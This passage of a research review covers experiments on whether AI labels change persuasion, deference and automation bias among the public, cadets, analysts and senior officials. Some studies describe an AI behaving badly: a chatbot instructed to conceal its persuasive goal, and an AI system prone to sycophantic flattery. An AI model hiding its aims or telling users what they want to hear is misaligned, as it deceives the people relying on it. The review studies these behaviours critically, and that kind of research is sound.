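Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some readers were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by about one point less under the AI label than under the human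 one, a difference that chance could easily explain, and by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief cannot explain the result.

The null result does not rule out a small effect. The interval for the difference between the AI and human labels ran from 2.89 points against the AI to 0.80 points in its favour. This allows for a penalty of up to about 30 per cent of the total persuasive effect, or a bonus of up to about 8 per cent. Any extra authority that readers gave machine-written arguments was therefore tiny in this setting. Older readers did react against the AI label, by about three points compared with the human label.

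There are at least two possible explanations for the contrast with the guessing experiments. Readers may not need the label when they can assess the reasons for themselves. Or the format may matter less than the human the machine was compared with, who was a policy expert here and a fellow participant in the guessing experiments. Because both the format and the human changed, the studies cannot separate the two explanations. If the first is right, "the model gives it 70 per cent" would be more dangerous to a minister on its own than at the end of a page of argument.

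Other experiments find that people rate content lower when it carries a machine label, though the label often doesn't make the content less persuasive. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in learning more about the policy, but their support for the policy was no different.

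Familiarity with generative AI seemed to reduce the penalty. Before the article, half the sample read a short neutral text about what generative AI is and how newsrooms use it. The interaction that Wang and colleagues report implies that perceived accuracy fell by about 0.24 points among people who had not read this text and by about 0.08 among those who had. The survey dates from mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the penalty may well be smaller today.

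People gave the article lower accuracy ratings without changing what they concluded about the policy, which is a problem for anyone who measures trust with a questionnaire. An official might likewise tell a researcher that she distrusts machine-written summaries and still act on one. The evidence on persuasion is mixed, however. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, mentions work by Teigen and colleagues in which an AI label made political arguments less persuasive.

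### When people already know it is a machine

Labelling a chatbot as AI barely changes how much it persuades people, because they can already tell what they are talking to. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 points with a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. Afterwards, 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group said they had been talking to a chatbot, and three in ten of those who had seen no label falsely remembered one. This null result is useful for judging disclosure rules, but it doesn't show that people treat machines and humans alike, since almost nobody in the experiment thought they were talking to a human.

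A third group saw the AI notice together with the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue for and to conceal its goal. The chatbot then moved opinion by only 6.3 points. This result bears on Sundar's suggestion that people trust machines partly because they assume machines have no motives. All the participants knew that a campaign was behind the conversation, yet showing them the instructions halved the chatbot's influence. Showing them a human canvasser's written instructions might have had the same effect, so the experiment can't establish that people overlook motives more readily in a machine. It does suggest that the minister would learn more from a note on who commissioned the forecasting model, and why, than from the word "AI" at the top of the page.

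*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system prone to telling users what they wanted to hear. A plain notice that the system was an AI made no measurable difference to how they saw it. Warnings about its flattery slightly lowered their trust in it but had little effect on how far they followed its advice.

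### Undue trust in a human label

Most experiments on persuasive texts cannot show whether readers deferred too much, because no one can say how much a message about drug imports should change a reader's mind. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Label Over Logic?* by asking 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 online comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy such as a hasty generalisation or a false choice between two options. Each person saw all the comments under the same label or with no label.

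On a scale from 1 to 5, the flawed comments scored 2.40 with no label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. Comments labelled as written by a human with AI help scored as high as those with the purely human label, while those labelled as written by an AI with human help scored about as low as those with the purely AI label. For sound comments, the label made no difference. People who saw the human-led labels also finished about three minutes faster, which suggests they checked less.

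This fits the definition of false authority used for machines, with the roles reversed. Bad reasoning gained credibility from a human byline, while a machine label made little difference compared with no label. An analyst's signature could mislead the minister in the same way. If she finds that she trusts signed papers more than model outputs, she may be trusting the papers too much.

The result should be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. The human label raised scores by almost a full point, far more than the label effects in most of this research, and the setting was unusual. Participants had just read an introduction to fallacies, and every second comment they then read contained one. Readers looking for mistakes may treat an AI label as a hint about where to find them.

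*LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use lowered trust in the people and organisations that disclosed it, mainly because others saw their work as less legitimate. An analyst who knows this has a reason not to disclose that a model contributed to the advice. The model would then influence the minister under the analyst's name, and an experiment that varied only the machine label would not detect that influence.

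### Pooled results

Hundreds of experiments have produced conflicting results, which a meta-analysis can combine. The usual measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual responses. Here, a positive d means that people favoured the machine. In the first experiment on the photograph, d was 0.42. If responses followed a bell curve, a random person from the algorithm group would give the advice more weight than a random person from the human group about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label had no effect.

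*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, pools 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It attributes the conflicting findings to whether people think AI is more capable than humans at a task and whether they think the task has to be tailored to an individual. People favour AI when it seems more capable and tailoring seems unnecessary (d = 0.27), and favour humans otherwise (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting as examples of tasks where people favour AI.

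On this account, an audience could prefer either a model's or an analyst's forecast of a border incursion. The forecast doesn't concern anyone's personal tastes, so tailoring hardly matters, and the preference depends mainly on which forecaster the audience thinks is better. This makes the theory less informative than it first appears. It is close to the claim that people prefer machines when they believe machines are better, and it leaves open how they form that belief and whether it is true.

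The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* tests a more objective substitute, whether the task is analytical, meaning that it calls for logical reasoning. People did not reliably favour AI for analytical tasks, even when the task needed no tailoring. The analytical nature of intelligence assessment is therefore not, on its own, a reason to expect people to defer to a machine that does it. Results also vary widely within each type of task. With eight outlying results removed, the supplement estimates that four out of five new studies of the most AI-friendly tasks should produce results between −0.14 and 0.67. The newest articles in the pool date from 2022.

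A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 effects from 76,142 people and finds mild aversion overall, with a d of −0.21. Its online results file, *Descriptive Statistics*, breaks this down in ways that bear on national security:

| Comparison | Average d |
|---|---|
| Human alternative is an expert | −0.27 |
| Human alternative is not an expert | 0.01 |
| AI acts with extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
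| AI has limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| Law and public safety | −0.45 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 |
| Published 2015 to 2019 | −0.42 |
| Published from 2020 | −0.12 |

The expert comparison helps to explain why algorithm appreciation looked so robust in the early experiments. In most of them, the human adviser was a fellow participant or a crowd of participants. A minister advised by intelligence services would instead be choosing between a model and an expert, and people tend to favour the expert. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer advice from human experts to advice from people like themselves, and that this preference may be stronger than any appreciation of algorithms.

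The row for law and public safety, the category nearest to internal security, shows more aversion to AI than the row for any other named field except transport, though it draws on only 28 effects. But the row for systems with limited autonomy shows almost no aversion, and a decision-support system that a person may overrule is closer to that description than to a machine that decides alone. Adding the rows together into a prediction would be a mistake, because the categories overlap and no single study varied them all.

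The most important caution is that the results have changed over time. In studies from 2020 onwards, the average effect on judgments of performance and competence was 0.02, which is close to zero, and the newest of those studies date from 2023. Experiments run when few people had used a language model may be a poor guide to how voters or junior officials react now.

Research on customers still finds some resistance. In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) combine 943 effects from 327 studies and conclude that customers can be sceptical of automated agents while still valuing their performance. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) analyse 468 effects with 82,751 participants and find that customers respond less favourably to AI on average. Shoppers and bank clients care about things that matter less to a defence ministry, such as being treated with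 warmth, so these averages are weak evidence about deference.

None of the pooled figures can measure false authority, because they record people's preferences without showing whether accuracy justified them. In *Not all AI is created equal*, 275 of the 440 effects come from comparisons with no information on whether the machine or the human performed better. An average of −0.21 might mean that people trust machines too little, or that they sensibly avoid bad ones.

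### Would voters back a strike because AI found the target?

Suppose the deputy minister's government wants to strike a convoy across the border, and a spokesman tells the public that an AI system identified it as an invasion force. An experiment could test whether more people support the strike when they are told the conclusion came from an AI system than when they are told it came from an intelligence analyst. Experiments that change only the source of the intelligence and then measure public support for force are hard to find, so it is still largely unknown whether the machine label increases support for a strike.

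The closest match is *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on Schneier on Security, the blog of the security writer Bruce Schneier. It quotes research that found trust in military AI varied with people's predispositions, the perceived stakes and the information on the screen. According to a reader's comment under the post, two of the studies compared AI with human analysts in strike scenarios, and people trusted AI more when they could see what data it had used. If that is right, the public, like the minister, wants to know about inputs. But a voter who trusts the targeting system and believes all the intelligence might still oppose the attack.

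Other experiments vary the autonomy of a weapon instead of the source of intelligence. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three such survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, which measured support for using force, trust in the system, and blame for the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. People may object to a machine that fires by itself but not to one that sorts photographs for an analyst, so these results cannot be assumed to apply to intelligence.

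Polls suggest that the public is cautious about military AI. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that 79 per cent of Americans wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Three quarters considered AI not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Both questions concern machines that act without a human, so a government could satisfy most of these respondents by stating that a general had approved a strike. Citing an AI finding as well might then raise support for the strike, lower it or make no difference.

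The experiments on other topics give conflicting hints. Gallegos and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that labels hardly changed readers' policy views, which suggests that the government would gain little by crediting AI. But those readers had an argument to assess. A public that hears only that "the system identified an invasion force" has no satellite images or reasons to examine, and is more like someone given only an estimate of a stranger's weight. In that setting the machine label did raise deference, though the comparison was with a human adviser who had no expertise.

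The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Half of the respondents would read that analysts had identified the convoy, and half that an AI system had. The stated accuracy and the general approving the attack would be the same in both versions. If about half of the public supported the strike, the experiment would need roughly 1,570 people in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. A further version, in which the convoy turns out to have been carrying refugees, could test whether attributing the identification to an AI system also changes whom people blame.

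### What online samples and small prizes can show

Many of these experiments recruited people through paid online platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Random assignment makes the comparison between labels fair within such a group, but the group may react differently from the general population. This concern is moderate, because Wang and colleagues drew their sample at random from British postal addresses and found an accuracy penalty that agrees with several earlier experiments on volunteers. In the results file *Descriptive Statistics*, online samples were a little more averse to AI than others (−0.26 against −0.16), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

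The objection that the stakes were low is harder to dismiss. In the same data, aversion was slightly stronger for tasks with serious consequences (−0.28 against −0.17), and again the difference is not statistically reliable. But those consequences were usually hypothetical. Only 21 of the 440 effects came from field settings, and only 52 came from studies that rewarded people according to their choices, often with a raffle ticket or a one-dollar bonus. People who briefly imagine being responsible for a medical diagnosis are not under the pressure a minister faces when troops may be about to cross the border.

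The lack of pressure in these experiments limits tests of some theories much more than others. A person alone at a computer can apply the machine heuristic or guess about an algorithm's data, so online experiments are a reasonable way to test both. But she faces no inquiry or hostile committee, and she has no reputation for judgment to protect and no superior who expects her to follow the system. If officials defer mainly for those reasons, an experiment with the public could show no label effect even if the effect were common in ministries.

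Voters are in nearly the same position as participants in online experiments on Prolific. A voter who reads about a strike spends a few minutes on the story, cannot check the intelligence, and will probably suffer no personal penalty for believing it. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the public that hears a government's claims than about the people who make national security decisions.

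## Experiments with soldiers, analysts and security professionals

Few experiments have tested people who work in national security. In the two that compared advice labelled as coming from a machine with advice labelled as coming from a human, professionals and cadets gave the machine's advice little or no extra weight. They mostly kept their first answers, and the cadets also responded to claims about how thoroughly an adviser had been tested.

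### Professionals who discounted everyone

Logg and colleagues ran one of these tests in 2016, the last of their numbered experiments. A US government employee who worked in national security sent the survey to email lists in the field, and 70 professionals took part, 67 of them men. Most worked for the government or its contractors. For comparison, 301 people from Mechanical Turk did the same tasks. The professionals volunteered through mailing lists and may differ from the profession as a whole, so the results are a first indication at best.

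All participants estimated the weight of the man in the photograph. They then gave probabilities that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin to leave the EU before July 2017. The advice on these three events came from an online forecasting tournament. Half the participants read that it was an algorithm's estimate, and the other half read that it was the average estimate of the tournament's forecasters. This human label was stronger than in most of the earlier experiments because it described a crowd of people who competed at forecasting such events.

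Lay people again gave more weight to the algorithm than to human forecasters. The professionals gave little weight to either source, less than the 0.30 usual in research on advice. The gap between professionals and lay people (d = 0.60) was about twice as large as the average effect of the label (d = 0.29). NSI (2019) summarised a talk by Logg on this work but mentioned only that professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than ordinary citizens did. That makes the professionals seem averse to algorithms in particular, although they discounted advice from human forecasters almost as much.

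The professionals also lost accuracy. Logg and colleagues used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is

Brier score = 2 × (probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and anyone who answers 50 per cent scores 0.5. Professionals and lay people did about equally well under the human label. Under the algorithm label the professionals did worse, because lay people moved towards the advice and they did not. So the professionals' problem was the reverse of false authority, since they gave useful advice too little weight.

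The evidence that participants discounted the advice heavily is much stronger than the evidence that doing so made them less accurate, which comes from only three events. Two of these were very close calls: Tesla's sales fell fewer than 4,000 cars short of 80,000, and the sanctions came on 29 December, two days before the deadline. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain's exit and 1.55 on the sanctions, which it had given a 12 per cent chance. Its average was 0.68, worse than answering 50 per cent every time. Had Tesla sold slightly more cars, the advice would have scored 1.28 on that question, and ignoring it might have looked wise.

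It is also unclear how expert these professionals were. They rated how often they made forecasts at work at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), compared with 2.3 for the lay sample. Many may have been protecting their confidence in judgement they had seldom tested. In both samples, people who said they knew what an algorithm was took less advice from either source.

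### Friend or enemy aircraft

Forecasting car sales has little in common with most military work. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) designed a task closer to what a junior soldier might do with a decision-support system. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Japan, South Korea, Australia, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only city dwellers.

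Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, five easier and five harder, with parts of the aircraft hidden. After each answer, a "team member" gave its own identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. In about one round in nine, no advice came and the first answer stood. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and said either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that it was still being tested and trained. The adviser's description and whether its advice was right were chosen at random.

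People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The claim of extensive testing raised switching by 1.7 percentage points for an algorithmic adviser and 1.6 points for a human one. Switching was about four points higher in harder rounds. Each extra aircraft a person identified correctly during practice lowered switching by about one point.

The effect of the machine label depended on how thoroughly the source was said to have been tested. People followed a well-tested human slightly more than a well-tested algorithm, but followed an algorithm still in testing more than a human still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an inexperienced analyst. If so, the label influences people most when they have reason to doubt the source, as a defence ministry might when it fields a new system early.

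One of their regressions seems to show a bigger label effect, with AI advice raising switching by 4.5 percentage points. This figure is misleading because the comparison group seems to include about 10,000 rounds in which participants received no advice and could not switch. If people switched 23 per cent of the time under both labels, averaging the 40,255 rounds of human advice with 10,002 rounds of no switching would give about 18 per cent, creating a gap of 4.6 points without any label effect.

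### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how reliance on AI changes with knowledge of it. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to fall in between. They based this on research showing that beginners often become overconfident after their first lessons.

To test it, they scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, using a two-question quiz, familiarity with the subject, and experience of programming and of AI products. They then fitted a curve to the rounds with AI advice. If x is the score, the part of the log-odds of switching that depends on background is

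1.289x − 1.547x²

This expression rises and then falls, peaking at x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Predicted switching starts at 20 per cent, rises to 25 per cent and then falls to 16 per cent. For familiarity alone, it rises more steeply, from 19 to 29 per cent, and then falls to 22 per cent.

The data support the rise in reliance on AI better than the later fall. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so most of them were on the rising part of the fitted curve. Only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly. The curve falls to 16 per cent only at a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86. At that score the curve gives about 19 per cent, close to its starting value. The data therefore suggest that people who know a great deal about AI rely on it about as much as people who know nothing.

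Switching also differs from automation bias, because the advice was right in about half of the rounds, so a person who switched less avoided some mistakes but missed some corrections. Horowitz and Kahn found some evidence that knowledge improved people's choices. Among those who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. But the study did not assign knowledge at random, and people who read about AI may differ from others in education or patience.

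### West Point cadets compared with the public

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft task to future army officers in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course at the US Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

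The researchers had reasons to expect either result. Officers who fear being too slow on an automated battlefield might rely on any system that could make them faster. But cadets know that they may one day use such systems in combat, and West Point teaches all of them something about AI.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
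| Switched after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (predicted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

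The summary statistics in the same paper give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public. The ratio between the two groups is therefore more reliable than the rates themselves.

Cadets switched almost equally often under the machine and human labels, with a difference of 0.4 points. With roughly a thousand rounds under each label, the uncertainty around that difference is about two points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest label effect. The claim about testing had a clearer effect on cadets, nearly doubling the rate at which they switched, but the public hardly reacted to it.

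Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response to the testing claim as good calibration, and outside the laboratory it would be sensible. In this experiment, though, the cadets faced a two-way choice and the advice was right about half of the time, however it was described. It was no better than a coin toss and deserved no weight, yet cadets deferred to it more when told of "extensive testing". This isn't false authority in the sense used here, because the cadets could not have known the advice was useless and the testing claim had the same effect when applied to human analysts. But a contractor who wanted a general to accept a poor model would apparently do better to advertise its testing than its use of AI.

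Kahn and colleagues measured net agreement (the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed) with the statement that AI is on balance more accurate than humans. It was −7 points among cadets and +27 among the public. If that belief drove deference, the label should have influenced the public much more than the cadets, but it had no reliable effect in either group. This is modest evidence against the machine heuristic as an explanation of what people do in this task.

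### What the West Point percentages count

The two sets of figures for wrong advice, 3.9 against 9.0 per cent and 8.3 against 18.2 per cent, describe the same behaviour with different denominators. For the first pair, Kahn and colleagues divided the errors by all easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right and nobody could make this error. That gives 20 errors in 516 rounds for cadets and 143 in 1,592 for the public. The second pair comes from a regression restricted to rounds with wrong advice, about half of the total, so the rates roughly double. The second pair is more useful for judging risk because it measures how often people followed the algorithm when it was wrong. About one cadet in 12 did so, compared with between one in five and one in six members of the public. The 95 per cent intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the public, do not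 overlap.

The figures for correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and they call the remainder algorithm aversion. But people who had already given the right answer had no reason to switch when the algorithm agreed, and the totals suggest that the calculation includes them. If 236 cadets each saw five easier aircraft and four of the nine conditions involved an algorithm, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The calculation uses 516, so it cannot have left out the rounds in which cadet and algorithm agreed. Roughly 260 of the 516 would have contained correct advice, and 229 ended without a switch. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of those 229 rounds their first answer was probably already right.

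This undermines two of the study's conclusions. One is that people in both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The other is that cadets and the public were equally averse to algorithms, which Kahn and colleagues infer from the similar rates of 44 and 45 per cent. Establishing either would require counting only the rounds in which the algorithm disagreed with the person.

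The same correction probably strengthens the finding on wrong advice. An algorithm's mistake can mislead only people who began with the right answer, which cadets did more often. They made fewer of these errors despite having more chances to make them.

The comparison has other problems. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task needs no knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI had changed little. The first point is fair, but the second is only an assumption, and their own earlier work suggests that even a little knowledge of AI changes how much people rely on it. The cadets also all came from one American institution, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. Comparing only Americans would have been very rough, because the public sample included an average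 of 78 young people per country.

Another concern is that the public sample scored only 52 per cent in practice, hardly better than guessing between friend and enemy, although the practice pictures had no time limit and nothing hidden. Some participants may not have understood the task or cared about it. A person who is guessing loses nothing by adopting someone else's answer, so part of the public's apparent over-reliance may have been a reasonable response to not knowing the answer.

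The experiment also tested only one of the two kinds of error in automation bias. It measured whether people followed wrong advice, but not whether they missed something because the machine gave no advice. When there was no advice, the survey moved on without letting participants reconsider. An intelligence analyst who reads only the images that software has flagged mainly risks missing what it failed to flag, and the West Point results are no evidence that cadets would resist that kind of error.

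### Stated trust and actual reliance

Surveys often ask professionals how much they trust or rely on a machine. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don’t Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, compared such answers with what people did. He recruited 75 analysts with a background in satellite imagery. The 47 who finished had eight years' experience on average. They counted four-door saloon cars in four blurry satellite images with help from an AI assistant, whose output Hood had invented. Some saw a single number. Others saw the results of six models, with statistics on how well each fitted the data, and had to decide which model to believe.

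Analysts who saw only the number reported relying on the assistant slightly more, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.06). Their counts were not reliably closer to the assistant's. In a second experiment, Hood gave 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency a similar task, counting errors in a text. Those with the simple format again reported more reliance (p = 0.001), but their answers again did not show it. The monograph's opening summary reports the opposite direction for stated reliance, but the detailed results of both experiments show more stated reliance with the simple format.

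The analysts with the six models were more accurate, missing the true count by about 3.9 cars compared with 6.1. In Hood's results, they also disliked the assistant less, although parts of his discussion describe the opposite. Since they had not copied it more closely, they may have looked harder at the images. This fits the suggestion that people contest a conclusion more effectively when they can see the reasoning behind it, but the support is weak because more than a third of the analysts dropped out.

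Some of the editors could choose the format they received. About two thirds of them took the simple one, and they were as accurate as people who were given the detailed format without a choice. Hood concludes that choice improves performance. However, 89 per cent of the people with a choice finished the task, compared with 45 per cent of the rest. The groups may no longer be comparable, because those who gave up may have differed in skill or patience from those who finished.

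Hood had no group that received the same number from a human colleague, so his work cannot show whether the machine label made a difference. It does give a reason to be careful with professionals' own accounts of how much they rely on algorithms. The West Point data show a similar mismatch. Cadets scored slightly higher than the public on an index of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59) but followed its wrong advice less than half as often.

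For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are much nearer to the top of the assessment chain. In October 2023 he asked each officer to rate their trust in nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology on a five-point scale. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which a computer varied nine features of the technology at random, including precision, autonomy, casualties and regulation, so that he could separate the effect of each. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko describes the group as a convenience sample of nearly 100 officers, which is small but provided over 800 ratings.

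Average trust, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 in descriptions with the highest toll, which one officer quoted in the study gives as 1,000 to 2,000. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, while news that China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no difference.

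These officers did not embrace a system just because it was an AI. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But the survey did not include a human adviser for comparison, and the officers never had to act on a recommendation. The scenario also fits this report's subject poorly, because it involved an army using new technology against a peer adversary, whereas a war room would be more concerned with assessing whether that adversary intends to attack. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes probably carry over to strategic decisions and invites researchers who doubt this to test it. But an officer could easily distrust an autonomous weapon while accepting a forecast that looks like routine staff work.

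### Does training explain the difference?

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by October 2024, urges them to reduce the risk of automation bias by training the people who use military AI. The West Point result looks encouraging for this policy, because all cadets take some classes on AI, and the academy's theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues think this education probably helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

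Kahn and colleagues' own data offer little support for AI education as the cause. In the regression on wrong advice, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow the algorithm, and being at West Point still made a large difference. The index of AI background is a crude measure of education, and a straight-line regression could miss the curve from the earlier study. But that curve also gives their explanation little support. They suggest that cadets are further along it, towards good calibration, yet the cadets' average score was 0.41, almost exactly where the fitted curve peaks and reliance on AI should be greatest. The match is rough because the two studies weighted the parts of the index differently, but it gives no sign that cadets were clearly past the peak.

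Skill at the task, rather than education about AI, is a strong candidate for why the cadets made fewer errors. They were much better at identifying aircraft, and confident people take less advice of any kind. The regression adjusts for practice scores, which made no reliable difference, but five pictures are a very noisy test of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of its influence. The cadets may also have made fewer errors because West Point selects its students, or because a cadet whose career may depend on such judgements has more reason to concentrate than a stranger taking an online survey.

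Feeling expert may affect how people respond to AI recommendations even when they have learned nothing useful. In another pair of experiments, Hood asked 260 online participants to act as film executives and choose which films to produce with advice from an AI. He made some feel expert by giving them tips that helped on a quiz, while others received irrelevant tips. When the AI's recommendations changed format, for example from words to percentages, participants who felt inexpert accepted more of them, while acceptance changed less among those who felt expert. Real expertise did not explain the difference, because few participants had experience of film production and Hood had written the tips so that they would not favour particular films. He also measured self-confidence and found that it did not explain the difference. Participants who accepted more recommendations reported relying on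 the AI more. A military course could likewise make officers feel expert without making them better at spotting a bad recommendation.

Other cadets were less cautious. In November 2023, Lushenko surveyed nearly 500 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students at civilian universities to become officers. He reports in the Modern War Institute essay that they trusted AI more than the war college officers did and were more willing to accept systems that misidentify targets, especially if the systems contributed a great deal to the mission. So preparing for a military career does not by itself make people wary of AI. The comparison is limited because the survey measured stated trust, and the groups differed in age and experience as well as training.

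The content of a training course probably matters more than whether one is offered. According to research that Kahn and colleagues review, the most effective measures make people engage critically with an output and check it independently. Simple explanations and very demanding ones can both increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. An image analyst might therefore benefit more from an hour spent finding lorries that the software had labelled as launchers than from a lecture on neural networks.

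West Point could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning half of a year's class to take such a course before the aircraft task and the other half after it. If the course reduced the rate of following wrong advice from 18 to 8 per cent, a study with about 180 cadets in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. This assumes that each cadet receives wrong AI advice in one easier round, as in the original study. A compulsory course with 529 students has enough people for this.

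The trial would have to measure how cadets respond to good advice as well as bad, and count only the rounds in which the adviser disagreed with the cadet. Otherwise a course that taught officers to ignore all advice would look like a success. Some cadets should also get the same advice from a human analyst. If the course made cadets equally resistant to human and algorithmic advice, it would have taught them to trust their own judgement, as Logg's professionals already did, which would help only when that judgement was better than the advice.

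## How senior officials and legislators respond to machine-derived advice

In a 2024 British exercise, senior officials were more suspicious of machine-derived intelligence than of the ordinary kind. Dutch civil servants gave an algorithm's prediction no more weight than a human expert's. Very little is known about whether legislators defer to machines, because researchers have mostly asked them about other things.

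### Sixteen officials and a fictitious classifier

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study of how analysts should present findings that came wholly or partly from machine learning. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) report the results in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, written for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. From June 2023 to January 2024, they held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and assessment staff. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from various departments and agencies discussed how they would respond to an imagined crisis.

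The officials faced a crisis over the security of an election and received assessments supposedly based on a machine-learning classifier, whose outputs the researchers had made up. They questioned these assessments much more closely than officials usually question intelligence. All were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources a person could follow. A minority also wanted to know how the model's makers had trained and evaluated it, and where it had been used before.

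The officials trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would let its findings trigger an investigation or guide the collection of more information, but they would not take high-stakes action on those findings alone. A deputy minister who thought the same way might accept that software had spotted a column of lorries near the border and order another satellite pass, but she would not rely on the software alone to conclude that the lorries were there to supply an invasion. The exercise is weaker evidence of how she would treat her 70 per cent forecast, because the officials saw a classifier's outputs, not predictions. Decision-makers may even welcome forecasts, since one interviewee said they wanted predictive models.

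The officials' insistence on corroboration makes sense for rare events. Suppose a foreign state is behind 100 out of every 10,000 batches of election posts, and a classifier flags 90 per cent of those batches and 5 per cent of the innocent ones. It will flag 90 hostile batches and 495 innocent ones, so a flagged batch has only about a 15 per cent chance of being hostile. If a second, independent source with the same error rates checks the flagged batches, it will flag 81 of the hostile ones and about 25 of the innocent ones. A batch flagged by both then has about a 77 per cent chance of being hostile.

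Knowledge of AI varied widely among the 16 officials, and those with technical expertise led the conversation, which shut the others out of parts of it. One participant admitted to knowing too little about AI to feel confident making a decision. The group considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room to answer questions. Officials who distrust a model might still follow a colleague who seems to understand it, a possibility that experiments on labels would miss. If that colleague vouches for a bad model, the group could accept the model's conclusion even if its members have no special regard for machines.

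### How far the result can be trusted

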